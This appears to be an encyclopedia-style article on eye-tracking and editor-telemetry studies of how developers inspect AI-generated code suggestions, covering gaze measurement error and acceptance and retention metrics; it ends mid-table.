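# Eye-tracking and telemetry studies of how developers read AI-generated code

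## How gaze and editor records capture code reading

Eye-tracking and telemetry studies of AI-generated code measure what developers do between receiving code from an AI system and relying on it. An eye tracker estimates where on the screen a person is looking. Telemetry is an automatic record of events in the code editor, such as suggestions shown, keys pressed and programs run. Researchers combine the two, often with screen recordings and planted errors, to find out how closely developers inspect code they did not write.

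AI-generated code reaches developers in three main forms. A completion tool such as GitHub Copilot shows an inline suggestion, grey text at the cursor that the developer can accept with one key, usually Tab. Researchers also call this "ghost text", as in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026). A chat assistant answers a request with a block of code in a side panel or browser window, and the developer copies over whatever seems useful. A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself. The developer often sees its work only afterwards, as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

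In all three cases, someone has to decide whether the code is right. The large language models behind these tools produce code that reads well and often works, but it sometimes contains logic errors or doesn't do what was requested, and such code can run without an error message. Many companies therefore require their developers to review generated code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* that the policies do not specify how to review it.

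### Four levels of inspection depth

Inspection depth is how far a developer has progressed from having code on screen to being able to say whether it is right and why. A student writing a program to count items in a list might be offered the completion `count--`, which subtracts one, when the program needs `count++`, which adds one. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) deliberately insert wrong suggestions like this, which they call attention checks, to see whether students reject them.

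| Level | What happened | In the example | What can record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On screen | The code was visible | The grey `count--` appears | Telemetry, screen recording |
| Looked at | The eyes rested on the code | The student's gaze stops on `count--` | Eye tracker |
| Tested | Someone ran the code and could see the result | The program prints a negative count | Telemetry, screen recording |
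| Understood | The person could find the fault or explain the code | The student says that the line should add one | Planted errors, quiz questions, interviews |

Developers don't always read, understand and test code in that order. A developer can run code without reading any of it and still discover a fault when a test fails. Another can stare at `count--` for five seconds and miss the problem. A record of someone looking at code is therefore weak evidence that they understood it, and a log full of test runs doesn't show that they read any of it.

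No sensor measures understanding directly, so researchers have to ask participants about it or plant wrong suggestions and see who accepts them. A student who ignores every suggestion also rejects the wrong ones, and so passes this check without reading anything. Accepting a wrong suggestion is more informative, because it shows at least that the student did not catch the error beforehand.

### From gaze samples to fixations

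Most research eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film its reflection. Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* that the light leaves a bright spot on the cornea, and that the distance between this spot and the centre of the pupil changes as the eye turns. To calibrate the tracker before recording, the participant looks at several known points on the screen, typically 5, 9 or 13, and the software works out how each eye position corresponds to a screen position. The tracker then produces gaze samples, each consisting of screen coordinates and a time. At 60 Hz, it produces one about every 16.7 milliseconds.

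Raw samples are jittery, partly because the eye is never completely still. Software therefore groups them into fixations, the pauses of the eye on one spot, and saccades, the fast movements between pauses. Two methods are common. A dispersion method identifies a fixation when samples stay within a small area for a minimum time. A velocity method computes how fast the gaze moves between samples and treats the slow stretches as fixations. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on ways of displaying generated code, used a velocity method with a limit of 20 degrees of visual angle per second and kept only fixations of at least 100 milliseconds.

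Other researchers use a longer minimum. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, counted a fixation only when the gaze stayed on one token (a single name, keyword or symbol in the code) for more than 200 milliseconds. Khojah and colleagues also use 200 milliseconds. The threshold affects the measured looking time, which is the total time that the eyes rest on a piece of code. If a developer skims a suggestion and rests on ten tokens for 150 milliseconds each (nine samples at 60 Hz), the measured looking time is 1.5 seconds with a 100-millisecond threshold and zero with a 200-millisecond one.

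Assigning fixations to tokens can also cause some to be lost. If the gaze rests for 300 milliseconds near the border between two short tokens, jitter or a small measurement error can split the fixation into two 150-millisecond pieces, and a rule that requires more than 200 milliseconds on a single token discards both. Such a rule probably loses brief or noisy looks at dense code most often.

The usual justification for counting pauses, or fixations, is the eye-mind hypothesis, which holds that the eye stays on what the mind is currently processing. Khojah and colleagues even describe a fixation as active processing of the content at that spot. That is a reasonable working assumption for averages over many people, but it is less reliable for one person and one line, because people also rest their eyes on code while thinking about something else. Developers can also take in part of a line without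 fixating it, because sharp vision covers a patch of at least 2 degrees or so. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, that is about 2 centimetres of screen, or four to five lines of tightly spaced code.

### From screen coordinates to code

A fixation at 545 pixels across and 306 pixels down tells a researcher very little until someone works out what stood there. With a static picture of code this is easy. In a working editor the text scrolls, files change places and the developer edits the lines. CodeGRITS, a plugin for the JetBrains family of editors, does the conversion while the developer works. Tang, An and colleagues, in *CodeGRITS*, describe these steps:

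1. The plugin receives a gaze sample from the tracker and computes its position relative to the top left corner of the visible editor.
2. A function of the editor converts that position into a file, a line and a column.
3. A second function finds the token at that place.
4. The plugin climbs the syntax tree, the nested structure that the editor derives from the code, and notes every larger unit that contains the token.

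The plugin takes 4.32 milliseconds on average to process each sample, according to CodeGRITS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. That is about a quarter of the interval between samples at 60 Hz, so the text will rarely move before the plugin finishes.

One record from the study of code repair by Tang, Chen and colleagues contains 18 consecutive samples, all on the name `printSummaryView` in line 26 of `ZooSystem.java`. The first and last timestamps are 286 milliseconds apart, which fits the sampling rate, since the 17 gaps between samples, at 16.7 milliseconds each, add up to about 283. The pause is long enough to be a fixation under either threshold. The plugin also recorded that the name belongs to a method call, and that this call is a statement inside the method `setupAnimals` of the class `ZooSystem`.

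A researcher can assign the same 286-millisecond fixation to any of these units. The chosen unit is called an area of interest, the eye-tracking term for a region of the screen to which researchers assign fixations. The class in this record runs from line 3 to line 499, so "the participant looked at the class" would be true even if the participant had looked only at one name in line 26. Smaller areas of interest therefore support more specific claims about what a participant looked at.

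CodeGRITS maps gaze only to text in the editor, so it misses the console, the browser and other programs, which is a limitation for studying AI tools. iTrace, an older and broader system, has a core program that connects to the eye tracker and separate plugins for individual editors. *iTrace-Chrome* (Rohrs, Kozak and colleagues, 2026) adds a plugin for the Chrome browser. The plugin recognises the elements of particular kinds of web page, including the GitHub pages where developers review proposed changes, but it needs a custom script for each new kind of page. GazeAide, a research prototype, has one part for the editor and another for chats with an assistant.

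If an agent inserts thirty lines at the top of a file, line 40 holds different code than it did before the edit, so adding up fixations by line number gives meaningless totals. The software in *gazel* (2021) tracks each code element through edits and moves, so gaze data stay attached to the element. CodeGRITS saves a copy of the file whenever it changes, so researchers can reconstruct what the participant had on screen.

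### How far off a gaze point can be

Every tracker misses by a little, and code is small. Su and colleagues seated their participants 60 centimetres from a screen, steadied their heads with a chin and forehead rest, and used a tracker that takes 1000 samples per second. The average error in their checks after calibration was still 0.42 degrees for the left eye. Converting that into pixels takes two lines of arithmetic:

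- 600 mm × tan(0.42°) ≈ 4.4 mm on the screen.
- The screen is 305 mm high and has 1080 rows of pixels, so one pixel measures about 0.28 mm, and 4.4 mm is about 16 pixels.

The average error of 16 pixels is roughly the distance from one line to the next in an editor with 13-pixel type and ordinary spacing. If the participant is looking at the middle of a line, a vertical error of 8 pixels is enough to put the fixation on the neighbouring line. If the error points in a random direction, its vertical part averages about 10 pixels, which is still above that threshold. The maximum error in the same checks had a mean of 1.15 degrees, or about 43 pixels, which is between two and three lines.

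Researchers can lower the risk of assigning a fixation to the wrong area by enlarging the text. Tang, Chen and colleagues set the editor to 20-point type, which spreads the lines out, though an error of 16 pixels could still cross a boundary. Su and colleagues assigned 86.7% of fixations to an area of interest, but some of those may have been assigned to the wrong one.

The error also drifts during a session, for instance when the participant shifts in the chair. Correction software tries to repair this afterwards by moving groups of fixations back onto the text. *Automated Fixation Error Correction to Support Eye Tracking Studies on Source Code* (2025) reports that an earlier method, by Palmer and Sharif, was about 90% accurate at assigning fixations to lines, but only 59% accurate for smaller units such as tokens. The paper introduces a method that also uses the grammar of the code, favouring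 the kinds of token on which programmers most often fixate. This method improved on uncorrected data by roughly 40%. However, moving doubtful fixations towards the places where readers usually look could hide a reader who looked somewhere unusual, and that reader may be the one of interest in a study of missed errors.

Webcams are cheaper than infrared trackers and let people take part from their own desks, but they are coarser in time as well as in space. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) reports that webcams take about 12 to 30 samples per second, against 100 to 1000 for infrared trackers. A pause of 100 milliseconds therefore yields only one to three webcam samples, too few to reliably separate a fixation from noise. In *Investigating the Feasibility of Conducting Webcam-Based Eye-Tracking Studies in Code Comprehension*, Fang, Wallace and colleagues (2026) recorded 49 people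 with a webcam and a research tracker at the same time. The webcam captured reasonably well which meaningful parts of the code people looked at, but it performed poorly on individual tokens. Data from another ten participants, who worked outside the laboratory, were noisier.

In *GAZEAIDE*, Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026) use a webcam to record "line visits", stretches of time that the GazeAide software attributes to one displayed line, together with the text of that line. They describe a visit as an estimate of exposure, not of fixation or understanding, and have yet to evaluate how reliably the software picks the right line during natural reading. As a measure of inspection depth, a line visit falls between a line being on screen and a developer looking at it.

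### Suggestions that never enter the file

Most of the tools above do not work on inline suggestions. They match a point on the screen to a place in the file, and a suggestion is not in the file until the developer accepts it. It may cover part of one line or overlay several, and it moves when the developer scrolls. It may also vanish at the next keystroke, which leaves researchers with nothing to assign a fixation to.

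Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *PosEyeDOM*, get around this by running the experiment in a web browser, using an extension for the web version of Visual Studio Code. A browser keeps a live model of everything on a page, the Document Object Model, which includes the position and size of each element. The grey text is an element of the page even though it is not part of the file, so PosEyeDOM can continuously read its position, content and timing from the model. It also infers whether the developer accepted the text, and merges the many small changes into labelled areas of interest that analysis software can load.

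Suppose a 16-pixel-high suggestion appears 400 pixels from the top of the screen at second 10.0. At second 10.8 the developer scrolls three lines, and the suggestion moves up to 352 pixels, where it stays until it disappears at second 12.1. A fixation 408 pixels from the top would be on the suggestion at second 10.5 but on something else at second 11.5. Researchers need the log of positions to distinguish these two cases.

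Rohrs and colleagues point out that the tool works only with the web editor, one model of eye tracker and that manufacturer's recording software, so for now it suits laboratory sessions better than everyday work. It also cannot remove the 16-pixel measurement error, which is about two characters of ordinary code. Because an inline suggestion begins where the developer has just been typing, a glance at the last word typed can register as a look at the suggestion. A developer whose eyes stay on the cursor can also read the first few grey characters without fixating on them.

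### Editor logs and screen recordings

Telemetry needs no special hardware, so it suits studies of large groups over long periods, but its findings depend on which events its designers chose to log. Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built CodeWatcher, a Visual Studio Code plugin that records eight events: opening a file, leaving a file, inserting, deleting, copying, pasting, switching away from the editor, and switching back. It logs the time of each event and any text involved. An accepted suggestion appears as an insertion if it is longer than three characters. A suggestion that the developer sees but doesn't accept produces no event, so researchers cannot use this log to calculate the acceptance rate, which is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown.

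Clover, the completion tool that Hutchison and colleagues built for their attention checks, logs when each suggestion appears and distinguishes five outcomes: the student accepts it with Tab, types it out by hand, accepts and then edits it, accepts and then deletes it, or ignores it. Hutchison and colleagues class an acceptance followed at once by an edit as a rejection. A simpler log would count the same keystrokes as an acceptance, so acceptance rates from different tools may not measure the same thing.

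Logs are most informative about testing. In a sample of CodeGRITS data published by Tang, Chen and colleagues, a participant accepts Copilot's code in a file called `Lion.java`, uses the editor's jump-to-definition command 47 seconds later, and runs the program 83 seconds after the acceptance. The participant may have been checking the code, but the run started from a different file, `ZooSystem.java`, and the log entry alone doesn't show whether the program reached the new lines or whether the participant studied the output. A run tests the accepted code only if it executes that code and produces a result that would look different if the code were wrong.

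Screen recordings fill some of these gaps. They show the browser, the documentation and the chat window, which editor plugins usually don't capture. CodeGRITS stores a timestamp with every video frame, so researchers can line up the video with the gaze data and the event log. However, somebody has to watch the video and decide what the developer was doing, which is laborious. A recording also shows only what was on the screen, not what the developer looked at. If an agent's diff stays open for two minutes, the developer may have read it the whole time or may have been answering a message on a phone.

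### Looking time and decision time

Two quantities in this literature go by the name "dwell time", and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about how carefully people read. Grabinger and colleagues list dwell time among the gaze measures, that is, as looking time. Hutchison and colleagues give the name to something that involves no eye tracker:

decision time = time of the developer's first action − time when the suggestion appeared

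The action can be accepting the suggestion, but it can equally be typing something else, running the program or clicking elsewhere.

Decision time doesn't show how long a developer looked at a suggestion. For example, a developer might finish reading the line above as a suggestion appears, look at the suggestion from 0.4 to 1.3 seconds after it appears, check a variable name further up the file, and press Tab at 3.2 seconds. The decision time is 3.2 seconds, but the looking time is 0.9 seconds. A developer who spent the same 3.2 seconds reading the assignment and then kept typing would have the same decision time but a looking time of zero. Very short decision times are just as ambiguous, because they also occur when a developer keeps typing and never notices the suggestion. Some developers accept a suggestion first and read it once it is in the file, and decision time doesn't include that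 reading.

Published averages for the time developers spend on a suggestion differ widely. In the classroom study by Hutchison and colleagues, 55 students took an average of 12.2 seconds to decide on one-line suggestions. Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, tracked the eyes of 35 professional and student developers and found that those who looked at a suggestion spent about 0.9 seconds reviewing it. The participants, tasks and tools differed, so the difference between the two figures isn't meaningful. Still, hardly anyone needs 12 seconds to read one line, so the students probably spent much of that time reading the rest of the program or the task description, or thinking, and some of that may well have been useful thinking about the suggestion. Hutchison and colleagues nonetheless describe students with longer decision times as having looked at the suggestions for longer,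 but their log doesn't show this.

With coding agents, even when to start timing is unclear. The agent may have changed the files before the developer opens the diff, and the developer may never press a key to accept the changes. A researcher then has to choose whether to start timing when the agent finishes, when the diff opens or when the developer first looks at a changed line, and only the last of these requires the developer to have looked at the change.

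## Which inline suggestions developers look at, and for how long

In *An Eye for AI*, a study of 35 developers, Alakmeh and colleagues found that developers looked at only about half of the inline suggestions they were shown, for an average of about 0.9 seconds each. They combined a high-resolution eye tracker with a detailed log of suggestions and edits to tell whether a developer's eyes reached a suggestion before it disappeared. Developers left more than 75% of the suggestions they looked at unused.

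### From shown to seen to used

For every 100 suggestions shown, these figures give a rough funnel:

- Developers never look at about 50.
- They look at about 38, perhaps more, without using them.
- They look at and use fewer than 13.

Developers looked at only half of the suggestions and used up to a quarter of those they looked at. An editor log without gaze data would show only that they used about 13 in 100 of all suggestions, which could be mistaken for a measure of the suggestions' quality.

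Suggestions that developers skip and never accept matter little when judging how well they check code, because those suggestions never enter the program. Suggestions accepted without a look are more worrying, and the funnel omits them because its 75% figure covers only suggestions that somebody looked at. If developers accepted just 2 of the 50 they never looked at, the number used would rise to 14 or 15, and about one in seven accepted suggestions would have entered the file unseen. The developer might still read that code afterwards.

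The funnel figures also depend on how "shown", "seen" and "used" are defined. Some default settings in PosEyeDOM, the same researchers' browser extension, could change such figures noticeably.

Suggestions counted as shown can include many that developers had no chance to see. A completion tool often replaces its suggestion as the developer types, so some suggestions last only a fraction of a second. The eyes typically need about 200 milliseconds just to start moving towards something new. If developers looked at 50 of 100 suggestions, but 30 of the other 50 vanished too quickly for anyone to look at them, then developers looked at 50 of the 70 they could have seen, or 71%.

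When determining whether a developer has "seen" a suggestion, the extension by default adds a margin of 22 pixels above and below it, according to the documentation by Alakmeh and colleagues. That is more than the height of an ordinary line of code, so a developer who is reading the previous line can register as looking at the suggestion. The margin is useful because eye trackers can misplace fixations vertically. In *Identifying Lines and Interpreting Vertical Jumps in Eye Tracking Studies*, Shamy and Feitelson asked 17 students to concentrate on one known line of text, and for most of them the tracker placed the fixations above that line, sometimes well above it. Without a margin, an error like this would make developers seem to ignore suggestions they were reading.

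Developers can also notice a suggestion without looking directly at it. Shamy and Feitelson's participants probably used peripheral vision to find lines that stood out because they were indented or bold. A block of ten grey lines stands out at least as much, and a developer who wants one line may dismiss the block just because of its size.

The extension counts a suggestion as used only if its exact text is in the file shortly after the grey text disappears. If a developer reads a suggestion, likes the idea and writes a slightly different version, the extension counts the suggestion as unused. Some of the 38 suggestions that developers looked at but didn't use, by this measure, may therefore have helped.

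Developers also look selectively at code that isn't AI-generated. *Tracing Software Developers' Eyes and Interactions for Change Tasks* (Kevic, Walters and colleagues) found that developers changing existing programs looked at only small parts of the methods they worked on. Attention also varies with the task. *How customization supports developer engagement* (Fraser, Deng and Thai, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study of student developers at UC Berkeley. The students gave nearly 19% of their visual attention to the AI chat during mechanical work, such as installing packages, but less than 1% when they had to work out what a cryptic function did. They ignored even accurate suggestions that would have saved them time. These percentages don't carry over to inline suggestions, because a chat panel is easier to ignore than grey text at the cursor, but they suggest that one overall figure can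 hide large differences between tasks.

### What fits into 0.9 seconds

In ordinary reading, a fixation lasts roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds, so a 0.9-second look allows time for three or four fixations. Adults read prose at about 200 to 300 words a minute, or three to five words in 0.9 seconds.

Code doesn't divide neatly into words, so characters may be a better unit. According to Shamy and Feitelson, a reader typically takes in about 8 letters per fixation. The three or four fixations in an average look would therefore cover 24 to 32 characters if they don't overlap. The line `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {` has 29. An average look is long enough to read one such line once, or about a sixth of a suggestion with six of them, but not to check further up the file what `n` stands for. Even this estimate is probably generous, since people read code more slowly than prose.

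However, 0.9 seconds is an average over suggestions that developers used and suggestions that they didn't, and very different habits can produce it. Suppose that developers use exactly a quarter of the suggestions they look at:

| | Look at an unused suggestion | Look at a used suggestion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers dismiss quickly and accept slowly | 0.6 s | 1.8 s | 0.9 s |
| Developers dismiss slowly and accept quickly | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |

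In the first case, a developer has time for about seven fixations before accepting a suggestion, compared with two or three in the second. The overall average is the same in both cases, but only the first would be fairly reassuring.

Looking time on a suggestion, like decision time, excludes any reading after acceptance, because PosEyeDOM closes the area of interest once the grey text disappears. To count that later reading, researchers have to track the accepted text in the file with software such as gazel or CodeGRITS.

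### Recognition or neglect

A short look may be all that a developer needs. Someone who is about to type `return total / count;` and sees exactly that in grey only has to recognise it, and three fixations cover its 21 characters. Rejecting a suggestion can be even quicker, because the developer only has to notice one mismatch. If the developer wants a loop and the suggestion begins with `return`, one fixation may be enough. More than three quarters of the looks that Alakmeh and colleagues recorded ended without the developer using the suggestion, so the average look might have been short even if the developers were very careful.

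I think this explanation is plausible for short suggestions, but recognition is a limited kind of check.

Developers who recognise a suggestion know that it matches their intention, but the intention may be wrong. For example, if `total` and `count` are both integers, `return total / count;` drops the fraction in many languages. A developer who forgot this would recognise the line at once and accept the mistake. Recognition also helps less with longer suggestions, since hardly anyone has six lines in mind word for word.

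Looking times alone can't settle how often a brief look is recognition and how often it is neglect. Four further kinds of data would help:

| Data | Expected with recognition | Expected with neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking time before acceptance | Longer for long or unfamiliar code | Similar for all code |
| Gaze after acceptance | Developers return to lines they had not foreseen | Developers move on |
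| The developer's plan, stated before the suggestion appears | Accepted code usually matches the plan | Accepted code often departs from it |
| Planted wrong suggestions | Developers reject most of them after a brief look | Developers accept many of them |

Hutchison and colleagues used attention checks to test whether students noticed errors in suggestions. Gaze data for the same suggestions would distinguish students who recognised an error from those who never saw it. Alakmeh and colleagues have published their data and scripts in a *Replication Package* (2026) and playback videos of the sessions on a companion website, so other researchers may be able to study how long developers looked at suggestions before accepting them without running a new experiment. Researchers who want to use stated plans or planted errors have to include them in the design from the start.

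### What gaze showed among students using Copilot

An earlier study offers some evidence about plans, because its participants had to think aloud. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) observed 21 students from an introductory programming course at a small American university. Each had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads numbers until the user enters zero and then reports whether more were positive or negative. They had Copilot in the editor and ChatGPT in the browser. The students had some warning about errors, because their professor had used both tools in class and had often discussed the tools' wrong answers.

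A Tobii eye tracker below the screen recorded the students' gaze. The software marked each fixation on the screen recording with a red circle that grew the longer the fixation lasted. Two researchers watched these replays and labelled their notes line by line, marking, for example, where a student had misunderstood the problem. They used gaze to interpret what students said and did, and the results are mainly descriptions of individual sessions. The study therefore can't provide a second estimate of how many suggestions people look at, but it does show why students looked at some of them.

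One student, who finished in five minutes, named three variables `num`, `pos` and `neg`, and Copilot offered a suitable loop. The student read it carefully, checked it against the problem description and accepted it. Another student glanced at suggestions while writing, read only some of them, and rejected one aloud. Both students had a clear plan, and the second student's behavior fits the idea of rejection at a glance quite well.

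Other sessions fit it less well. A student who struggled with the problem read a suggested loop carefully, saw that it added up the numbers instead of counting them, and ignored it. Another student didn't look at all when Copilot offered a long block for a different problem. That did no harm, but a moment later the student accepted a line declaring five number variables, deleted one of them, and built the program around exactly four inputs, when it had to handle any number. The program passed 1 of the automatic grader's 25 tests. Reading the accepted line more slowly might not have helped, because it was valid C++ that didn't suit the problem.

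Prather and colleagues suggest that the successful students had begun to develop "negative expertise", Marvin Minsky's term for knowing what doesn't work. This would explain how someone can quickly reject a suggestion for good reasons. But this interpretation is based on a few sessions, and these students also had better grades and finished sooner, so they may have understood the problem better.

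Individual students accepted between 10% and 53% of suggestions. The ten students who ran into difficulties accepted about a third on average, and the other eleven about a quarter. Three of the ten, with rates of 46% to 53%, account for the whole difference. The other seven accepted about 25%, the same as the students who didn't struggle.

One student said after the session that they hadn't used Copilot, although the recording showed them typing out its suggestions character by character. Neither interviews alone nor a log that counts only Tab presses would have revealed this.

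### Whether each look is an interruption

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that each suggestion, however briefly the developer reviews it, is a "micro-interruption" that disrupts the flow of work. But fifty looks of 0.9 seconds per 100 suggestions add up to only 45 seconds, or about 3.6 seconds for each suggestion used. Typing a 30-character line at 40 words a minute takes about 9 seconds, so the developer saves time if only looking time is counted.

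The argument therefore depends on how much time developers lose picking up the interrupted thought after each look. They look at suggestions about four times for every one they use. If they lose more than about 1.4 seconds of concentration per look, on top of the looking time, they lose more than the 9 seconds they save on typing. This break-even point is rough, since some suggestions are much longer than a line and some save the developer from looking something up, but it is low enough to take the argument seriously.

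Prather and colleagues identified "interruption" as a distinct difficulty, in which frequent suggestions keep a student from concentrating on the problem. One student stopped to consider suggestion after suggestion and told Copilot, "No, go away, please stop what you are doing." Another described forgetting a thought after being given something else to think about. These students were beginners working under a time limit, and asking them to think aloud may have prompted complaints about suggestions they would otherwise have ignored. Experienced developers may lose their train of thought less easily.

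Research on other interruptions also finds that they slow people down, but its numbers don't apply to inline suggestions. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which demanding on-screen interruptions significantly lengthened the time people needed to understand code. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for interruptions during bug fixing. If developers needed 10 minutes to recover from each glance at grey text, the 50 looks in the funnel would use up more than eight hours, so a suggestion they can ignore by typing on must be a far milder interruption.

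Timing also seems to matter. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study with 229 prompts from an AI assistant, developers were most receptive just after finishing a piece of work and often found prompts disruptive during focused coding. These prompts were notifications offering help, which are more intrusive than inline suggestions. Some completion tools now take timing into account. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes one that withholds suggestions while the developer is typing rapidly or making many corrections.

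Higher acceptance rates are weak evidence that such timing reduces interruptions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* reports a two-month trial by Al Awad and colleagues in which adjusting the delay before suggestions raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6% and cut wasted requests to the model by 75%. Suppose a wasted request is one whose suggestion nobody accepts. Of 1,000 suggestions, developers originally accept 49 and leave 951. Removing 75% of the 951 leaves about 238, which raises the acceptance rate to 49 out of 287, or 17%, even though developers accept no more suggestions than before. Most of the improvement could therefore come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Developers may well find that pleasant, but it doesn't show how much the unwanted suggestions had disturbed them.

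A more direct test would withhold suggestions at random moments and compare how soon developers resume typing, and how many mistakes they make, with and without a suggestion on screen. An eye tracker would show which suggestions they looked at. If developers slow down only after suggestions they looked at, looking at them causes the interruption. If they also slow down after suggestions they never looked at, grey text is distracting even at the edge of vision, and the half of suggestions that developers skip would disrupt their work too.

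## What acceptance and retention records show

Eye-tracking studies usually cover a few dozen people, while editor logs can cover thousands of developers at work. The large-scale figures on inline suggestions are therefore mostly acceptance and retention rates. Retention is the share of accepted code that is still present, unchanged or nearly so, at a later point. Both rates describe what happened to the text, so researchers have to infer whether anyone read it.

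### The completion funnel

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tracked Copilot's suggestions in stages. The first stage is an opportunity, when the plugin determines that a completion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. Over four weeks in early 2022, the average user had 13,085 opportunities, was shown 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. The plugin checked the accepted text after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds.

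| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 120 seconds | 56% | 80% |
| 300 seconds | 51% | 77% |
| 600 seconds | 46% | 76% |

The percentages are shares of accepted suggestions, averaged over users. About two thirds of the suggestions that changed within ten minutes changed in the first 30 seconds.

"Mostly unchanged" means that the Levenshtein distance between the accepted text and the later text is less than 33%. This distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. If a developer accepts `if (age > 18) {`, which has 15 characters, and corrects `>` to `>=`, that is one edit, or 7%, so the suggestion counts as mostly unchanged even though the program now behaves differently. Renaming `age` to `customerAge` instead would not change what the program does, but it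 takes nine edits, or 60%, so the suggestion would no longer count.

Ziegler and colleagues built the funnel to track perceived productivity, not reading. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to usage data. Respondents rated statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with the combined answers, at 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of about zero. A high acceptance rate can also be accidental. Ziegler and colleagues mention a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions.

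Copilot's developers still measure acceptance and retention. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts "accepted and retained characters", those that a user accepts and has not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes. It also separates suggestions that users explicitly dismiss from those they ignore. In one experiment, the team kept the same model but stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. A change in the display alone can therefore change these counts.

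### How the definition changes the number

Ansible Lightspeed is a completion service for Ansible, a language for automating IT systems. The user describes a task in a line of English and presses Enter, and the service suggests the code, about six lines on average. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024), the researchers collected data from 10,696 users over 13 months and analysed the suggestions shown to the 3,910 who came back after their first day. Their counts support at least three acceptance rates:

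| What counts as accepted | Suggestions | Share of the 62,099 shown |
|---|---|---|
| The user pressed Tab | 40,938 | 65.9% |
| The user also kept the suggestion, changed less than half of it and left the module name alone | 30,483 | 49.1% |
| The user made no edits at all | 24,811 | 40.0% |

The module name identifies the action the task performs, so replacing it usually means the suggestion was wrong from the first word. Sahoo and colleagues call the 49.1% figure the "strong acceptance rate".

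Most of the difference between 65.9% and 49.1% comes from 7,436 suggestions that users accepted and then deleted. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some users found the grey text hard to review, so they pressed Tab to accept it, read it properly and then removed it. If so, many of these deletions reflect careful checking. But users may also have been trying out different descriptions and throwing away the results, and the log doesn't show which happened.

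Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, in *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, measured retention by matching each generated line against the file the student submitted. They first recorded the screens of ten students using Amazon's CodeWhisperer, and used what they saw to design the CodeWatcher plugin. With the plugin running, ten other students then wrote six small Python programs, in three pairs of increasing difficulty.

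| Tasks | Generated code lines | Lines found in the final file | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Python | 613 | 237 | 39% |
| File manipulation | 452 | 260 | 58% |
| Operating system | 487 | 314 | about 65% |

Javahar and colleagues propose that the students came to trust the tool more, or that harder tasks encouraged them to accept more of its suggestions. These explanations are hard to separate because the tasks became harder as the students gained practice. The suggestions may also have suited the later tasks better, or the students may have been less able to spot flaws in the suggestions.

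The sample is also too small to support much of a trend. Two of the ten students made 52% of the generated insertions in the last pair of tasks, and each pair of tasks has at least one student with no recorded interactions, possibly because logging failed. One student's published interaction counts are identical in all eleven categories for the second and third pairs, probably because of a copying error.

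Davalos and Zhang (2026) report much lower figures in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, a reanalysis of editor logs from short programming tasks. They found that only 13.7% of 452 accepted completions survived intact to the end of the task, and they classed 62.2% as discarded. They cut each completion into overlapping 20-character pieces and searched for these in the final code. A 40-character completion has 21 such pieces, and changing one character near the middle breaks 20 of them. Some of the completions classed as discarded may therefore have needed only a small correction, and Ziegler and colleagues would have counted those as mostly unchanged.

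Studies of agent-written code have the same problem. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds a significant difference in retention with one method of matching lines but not with another.

The acceptance rate depends partly on how many suggestions are shown. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested a filter that hides suggestions when it predicts that the developer won't accept them. The acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though these falls were not statistically significant. Developers probably wouldn't have looked at some of the hidden suggestions anyway, just as they didn't look at about half of the suggestions in the study by Alakmeh and colleagues.

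Acceptance also seems to depend heavily on habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* describes a model trained on logs from a large technology company. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it predicted the outcome with 92% accuracy before the suggestion appeared. The most useful inputs included the developer's past acceptance rate and the version of the editor. Developers may still read the suggestions before deciding, since someone who writes routine code may get good suggestions all day and approve each one. But if past behaviour predicts acceptance this well, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how carefully the developer read each suggestion.

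### Rejections too fast for reading

Timing can sometimes show that a developer rejected a suggestion without reading it. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, call a rejection "blind" if it comes within 0.3 seconds of the suggestion appearing. They chose this cut-off because developers in pilot studies consistently dismissed suggestions that quickly without reading them. The eyes need about 0.2 seconds to start moving, which leaves at most about 0.1 seconds for reading. In most of these cases, the developer was probably already about to press the next key.

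The researchers logged nine developers in the trial that raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6% by delaying suggestions:

| When suggestions appeared | Rejections | Blind rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
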